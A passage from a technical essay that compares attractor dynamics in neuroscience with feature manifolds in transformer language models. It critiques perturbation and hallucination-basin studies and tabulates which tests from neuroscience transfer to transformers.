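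The centroids for orders of magnitude formed no clean curve and followed no clear order, although a probe could partly recover the magnitude. Of the 20 sparse features that varied most with magnitude in each Gemma layer tested, none rose or fell steadily with it. That is weak evidence against a curve, because features that each cover one range of magnitudes wouldn't rise or fall steadily either. These findings also don't contradict the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers from 0 to 99, since most of those numbers have the same order of magnitude.

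Bassi and Tomar propose that simple one-dimensional shapes appear when the model can read the quantity from the token itself, and more complicated shapes appear when it has to combine information from several positions. Bracket depth is a poor example of the first case, because an opening bracket is the same token at depth 2 and at depth 7, and its depth depends on the brackets before it.

They also looked for heads that twist the curves as Haiku's boundary heads do. Their twist score measures how much a head's query matrix changes the relative distances between centroids. Qwen's heads scored much higher on indentation than Gemma's (a maximum of 0.80, compared with 0.21 and 0.33), and the highest-scoring ones kept the indentation levels in order. But a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that only rotated the curve would score zero. The score also ignores the key matrix, which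 is needed to produce the second curve for alignment. These results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the mechanism in Haiku.

Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced each activation's components along the three leading directions with those from a token with a different value. The probes became much less accurate, while replacing components along random directions made almost no difference in nearly every case. Bassi and Tomar call this causal confirmation in their conference abstract, but in the full paper they are more careful and note that the test measures the probe rather than the model's behaviour. Since they chose the directions to separate the values, a large effect on a probe for those values is almost guaranteed. No one has yet tested whether any of these models uses the shapes to close a bracket or indent a line.

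## Where the comparison between brains and transformers fails

The fly's heading and Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count are both running totals, but only the fly has to store its total. The fly cannot revisit past turns, so its compass must carry the total forward, and errors build up. Haiku can attend to every token since the last newline and recomputes the count at each position. Shifting the bump of activity in the fly's compass changes its later headings. If Gurnee and colleagues are right about how Haiku counts, changing the count at one token should hardly affect the count at the next.

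### One map repeated or many maps in a row

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. In discrete time steps, the system is

x_(t+1) = F(x_t)

with the same F at every step. In a transformer, each layer l adds the outputs of its own attention heads and MLP to the residual stream, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets out. With c_l for the activations at earlier token positions, a forward pass (one run through all the layers) is

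x_(l+1) = x_l + g_l(x_l, c_l), for l = 1, 2, …, L

In a transformer, the function g_l differs at every layer, so an activation that layer 5 leaves unchanged is a resting state only for layer 5, and layer 6 may still move it. The process also stops at layer L, which is 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, so where an activation would eventually settle is undefined.

Suppose a layer rescales a two-coordinate vector to length 1, which puts it on a circle. The layer removes any change to the vector's length but preserves changes to its angle. Applying this map repeatedly would give a ring attractor. But a transformer with this as one of its 32 layers would apply the map only once, and the next layer might stretch the circle or not use it.

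Persistence across layers is weak evidence of a manifold, because if a layer adds nothing, every activation persists, however far it is from any manifold. Khona and Fiete point out that a system in which every state is at rest would have no resistance to noise.

A return to the manifold is also weak evidence. They note that a feedforward projection into a few dimensions can produce low-dimensional activity and quickly erase perturbations. They consider the decisive test to be whether the same states persist across conditions and after the removal of tuned input (input that favours some of the states over others). In a forward pass, the prompt supplies the starting activations, and attention keeps bringing in information from it at every layer.

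### Following a push through the layers

Researchers can still measure what each layer does to a small push δ. If J_l is the Jacobian of layer l, the layer turns δ into J_l δ, and the gain is the push's new length divided by its old length. In a continuous attractor, the gain along the manifold stays at 1 over many steps, while pushes off the manifold shrink towards zero. A transformer doesn't have to behave this way, but its layers might still shrink pushes off a feature manifold more than pushes along it. A gain of 0.9 per layer would leave 12% of a push after 20 layers.

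The residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, which can make a pushed activation appear to recover. Suppose a push is as long as the original activation and perpendicular to it, so the cosine similarity between the pushed and original activations is 0.71. If later layers make the original component ten times longer without changing the push, the similarity rises to 0.995. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, describe this illusion in untrained networks that apply the same layers repeatedly.

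Hahami, Sinha and colleagues report stronger evidence of recovery in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025). They added vectors for concepts such as "dust" to the activations of one sentence in a prompt to Llama 3.1 8B. Over later layers, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed activations rose towards 1, and the component along the added vector decayed exponentially. Growth of the residual stream can't explain that decay.

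But information about the disturbance survived. When Hahami and colleagues disturbed one of ten sentences at layer 2, the model could identify the sentence in up to 88% of trials, compared with 10% by chance. Part of the disturbance had evidently affected other directions or token positions, so the decay along the original direction did not mean that the model had returned to its original state.

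Later layers can also restore what an intervention changes if another copy of it remains. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports rotating a narrow subspace close to the model's prediction about an eighth of the way through the network. By the second-to-last layer, the subspace was within 0.2° to 1.7° of its usual orientation in seven dense models. Recovery was weaker in three others, and on more varied prompts one of them was still up to 30° off. The rotation left most of the residual stream intact, so later layers could have rebuilt the subspace from the rest.

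A push along the manifold helps distinguish these explanations. If later layers restore the value from context, they should undo this push too, whereas an attractor would keep the new value. Researchers could also block attention to the tokens that carry the original value and see whether the recovery disappears.

### Activation plateaus

The closest thing to an attractor's basin in an ordinary transformer is an activation plateau, a region in which moving the activation hardly changes the output. Janiak and colleagues measured plateaus by moving from one prompt's activation A towards another's, B, and recording

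d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F gives the last layer's activation and α goes from 0 to 1. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the change from one plateau to the next became more abrupt in larger models and with more training. In untrained models, d(α) was nearly a straight line. The plateaus are therefore something the models learn, although Janiak and colleagues mention that Gemma was an exception.

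Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large come from the MLPs. When they held the MLP outputs constant while moving the activation from A to B, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the attention outputs constant made little difference, so attention was not restoring the original activation from context. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without layer normalisation, the step that rescales activations before each block.

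Each layer sharpened the boundary a little more. If ten layers each stretch distances at a boundary by 20% and shrink distances elsewhere by 20%, distances at the boundary grow about sixfold and the others shrink to about a tenth of their original size. This resembles activity flowing into separate basins, but it can happen without applying the same map repeatedly and without a resting state. A network that gives the right answer and tolerates small variations in its input would likely have plateaus anyway.

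In a continuous attractor, the response should also stay flat when activity moves off the manifold and change evenly when activity moves along it. The response changes in steps along Llama's weekday ring, so by this measure the ring is more like seven basins than one continuous attractor.

### The loop through generated text

A language model does apply one map repeatedly when it writes. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again with the same weights:

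s_(t+1) = G(s_t, ε_t)

where s_t is the text so far and ε_t is the random choice of token. But each step makes the text longer, so the same state never recurs. To look for an attractor, researchers need to define the state as something that can recur, such as the latest paragraph. Repeated paraphrasing does this, because each version replaces the last. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, cite a finding that paraphrasing leads to a cycle of two versions, and "attractor" may be the right word for it.

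Generating text token by token can make small errors vanish and large ones persist even if the model has no feature manifold. A perturbation to the activations permanently alters the text if it changes the chosen token. A smaller one may leave the token and the text unchanged, although the model can still use the altered activations from its cache when it processes later tokens.

### Published claims of attractors

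Chytas and Singh's main claim is about layers, not paraphrasing. They found that prompts about the same fictional world, such as Harry Potter or Narnia, produce similar activations at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. They call the average activation for each concept an attractor. To support their claim, they approximate the model's layers by repeatedly applying a single contraction, V → MV + t.

Repeatedly applying a contraction always leads to a fixed point, but this repetition occurs in the approximation, not in Llama itself. The approximation also uses a separately fitted map for each concept, with about 17 million numbers in M alone, although all prompts pass through the same layers in Llama. The practical methods work well, for example in blocking answers about particular authors, but they require only clusters of similar activations.

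*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) also uses clusters as evidence. Its convergence index is the average distance between categories minus the average distance within a category. The index rose in the middle and later layers of three small models, which Pandey and colleagues interpret as convergence into attractor basins. But the index can rise when nothing has converged. For example, if the distance within categories grows from 0.5 to 0.7 while the distance between them grows from 0.6 to 1.2, the index rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Pandey and colleagues didn't perturb the activations, and they describe their findings as observational. The caption of their figure on ambiguous words attributes a ratio to "mock data", so that result needs checking.

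In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) perturbed Llama's activations by moving them to points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components. They then followed the activations for 12 steps, counting each attention or MLP block as one step. Activations perturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back towards their usual path, while those perturbed at layers 0 and 31 often ended up far from it.

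Fernando and Guitchounts fitted the plane to activations from all layers together, so it probably reflects growth across layers, which could carry very different starting points in the same direction. They also used only one prompt. If activations from many prompts returned to the same path, the layers would be erasing the differences between prompts. If each prompt's activations returned to their own path, context would be a likely explanation. Fernando and Guitchounts use the cautious term "pseudo-attractor".

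*Hallucination Basins* (2026) presents a theorem in which each layer has its own basin, and activations inside one basin enter a smaller basin at the next layer. This is a reasonable description of a funnel, but the contraction follows from the proof's assumptions, which include nearly uniform attention and normalisation after each addition to the residual stream. Most current transformers normalise before each block instead.

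Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, comes closest to the definition by treating one step of text generation, including the chosen token, as the map. Akarlar sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 27 of the prompts produced both correct and false answers. Copying one activation from a false run into a correct run made the answer false in up to 87.5% of trials. Copying one from a correct run into a false run corrected the answer in at most 33.3% of trials. Akarlar concludes that false answers form a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

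The runs diverge at the randomly chosen first token, which then stays in the text. That alone could make the rest of the answer consistent with it. Correct answers were also rare on these prompts, at only 10.4% of new samples without a patch. The controls tested whether unrelated patches corrected wrong answers, but not whether they made correct answers wrong, which may be easy to do.

The evidence that leaving the basin takes sustained intervention is particularly weak. Patching four steps at layer 20 corrected 33.3% of false answers (8 of 24 trials), compared with 12.5% (3 of 24) for patching the first step alone. But elsewhere the study reports 29.2% (7 of 24) for the same single-step patch.

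### Networks that can have attractors

Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains that the definition of an attractor therefore applies to them directly. Blayney and colleagues ran four such models for 128 loops. Three (Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama) quickly settled, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Each layer in the block had its own fixed point, so a settled model repeated the same cycle of activations in every loop. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that different tokens in Huginn settle after different numbers of loops. The models in *Solve the Loop* (2026) are designed to approximate a fixed point by repeating a module until its output nearly stops changing.

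These fixed points are not necessarily memories. The models that settled receive the input e again in every loop:

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e)

where R contains the non-linear parts. The largest eigenvalue of A had a size of about 0.5 in the converted models Blayney and colleagues measured, so the linear part alone would eventually halve a push with each loop. Seven weekdays could then have seven fixed points arranged in a ring. But if an experimenter pushed the state from Monday to Tuesday, it would return to Monday, because e still represents Monday. To test for a ring attractor, researchers would have to stop supplying e and see whether the state kept its position.

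Labovich (2026) proved in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that, under mild assumptions and for almost all values of the weights, looped networks that don't receive the input again have only isolated fixed points, and the Jacobian there never has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. A perfectly continuous ring or line of fixed points therefore requires exact tuning or a built-in symmetry, much as in the fly's compass. An approximately continuous ring or line is still possible, since an eigenvalue of 0.999 keeps about 90% of a displacement after 100 loops.

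State-space models carry a state from token to token, with a rule such as s_t = A s_(t−1) + B u_t for input u_t. If A is fixed and the input stops, the resting states satisfy As = s. These states form a point, a line, a plane or a larger flat space, so a single linear layer can have a line attractor but not a ring attractor. A ring would need some non-linearity in the loop, for example from feeding generated tokens back as input.

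Recurrent networks trained to track an animal's position from its movements can have any of these attractors, and some develop cells like grid cells. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete varied the design of such networks on a large scale and concluded that the results may depend more on implementation choices than on the task. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) is more favourable and describes several networks that developed hexagonal grids when trained on this task. But it adds that none has been reported to update position through cells that respond to both position and direction, as the standard attractor models do. So even a network that can have attractors may produce grid-like cells by a different mechanism from the one in those models.

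### Differences that favour one side or the other

Researchers have much better access to transformers than to brains. They can read the whole network and repeat a run exactly, so any difference after an intervention comes from the intervention. Noise in brains does help in one way, by supplying small natural perturbations. In recordings that Khona and Fiete cite, head-direction activity that strayed from the ring because of noise flowed back to it.

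Researchers can also run as many interventions on a transformer as they like, which makes it easy to find one that looks good by chance. Akarlar tested 28 layers and highlighted the best, where the intervention corrected 8 of 24 false answers. If every layer had the average success rate of 16% and the results were independent, the best of 28 layers would correct at least 8 answers about 55% of the time. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and testing it on another would solve this problem.

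A large effect can also be misleading. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama whether it had detected an added vector. In the best of 40 settings, its accuracy was 97.3% after they adjusted for its usual preference for "no". But the vector also made Llama more likely to answer "yes" to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two effects correlated at 0.999 across the 40 settings, so the apparent detection was just a general shift towards "yes".

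Manifold claims are easier to test in brains than in transformers because of differences in their input. A mouse turning its head passes through every angle in between, whereas a prompt consists of discrete tokens. Researchers can also record from a brain during sleep or in darkness, when sensory input is reduced, but a transformer has no activity without a prompt. Longer contexts, such as the lists of numbers used by Sarfati and colleagues, can supply intermediate values, but the model is still responding to input.

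Another advantage of the head-direction circuit is that it seems to represent little besides head direction. According to Khona and Fiete, the activity of the whole mammalian circuit lies on one ring. A transformer's residual stream carries many features at once, often in overlapping directions, and the weekday ring occupies only a small part of it. Pushing an activation off the weekday ring may therefore move it along another feature's manifold. If the layers erased all such changes, they would also erase the rest of the sentence's meaning.

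### Which tests transfer

| Test in neuroscience | Use in an ordinary transformer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting holes or fitting shapes | transfers | needs many values of the concept |
| Equal steps in the variable cover equal lengths | transfers | shows spacing, not integration |
| Comparison with null models | transfers in altered form | word statistics become part of the baseline |
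| Relations between cells stay fixed across environments | transfers in altered form | prompts and tasks vary, but the input remains |
| Push along the manifold | transfers in altered form | later layers and the output replace duration |
| Push off the manifold | transfers in altered form | needs comparison with pushes along other features |
| Change through the normal update pathway | transfers | researchers edit the tokens that update the value |
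| Wiring diagram | transfers | weights also give the strength of each connection |
| Persistence in darkness or sleep | does not apply | no activity without a prompt |
| Drift to preferred positions at rest | does not apply | no period of rest |

The last two tests could be used in a looped transformer if researchers stopped supplying the input between loops.

### Whether attractor tests are the wrong standard

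It would be unfair to reject a feature manifold for not being an attractor. Attractors let a circuit hold a value despite noise after the input has gone, while a transformer computes without noise and can still access its input. Khona and Fiete note that a few feedforward steps can correct errors and retrieve a stored memory from part of it, and they consider recurrence essential only for persistent activity and integration. Llama can add numbers using circular representations, and Haiku can compare two curves, without a ring attractor.

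This argument shows that attractor dynamics shouldn't be treated as a requirement for computation. Papers that claim to have found attractors still have to meet the definition of one. In neuroscience, the tests also help show whether a circuit produces its manifold or inherits it from its input. That question still matters for transformers, but researchers can't use recordings made during sleep to answer it. They need other methods, such as comparing the ring with the shape predicted from word counts.
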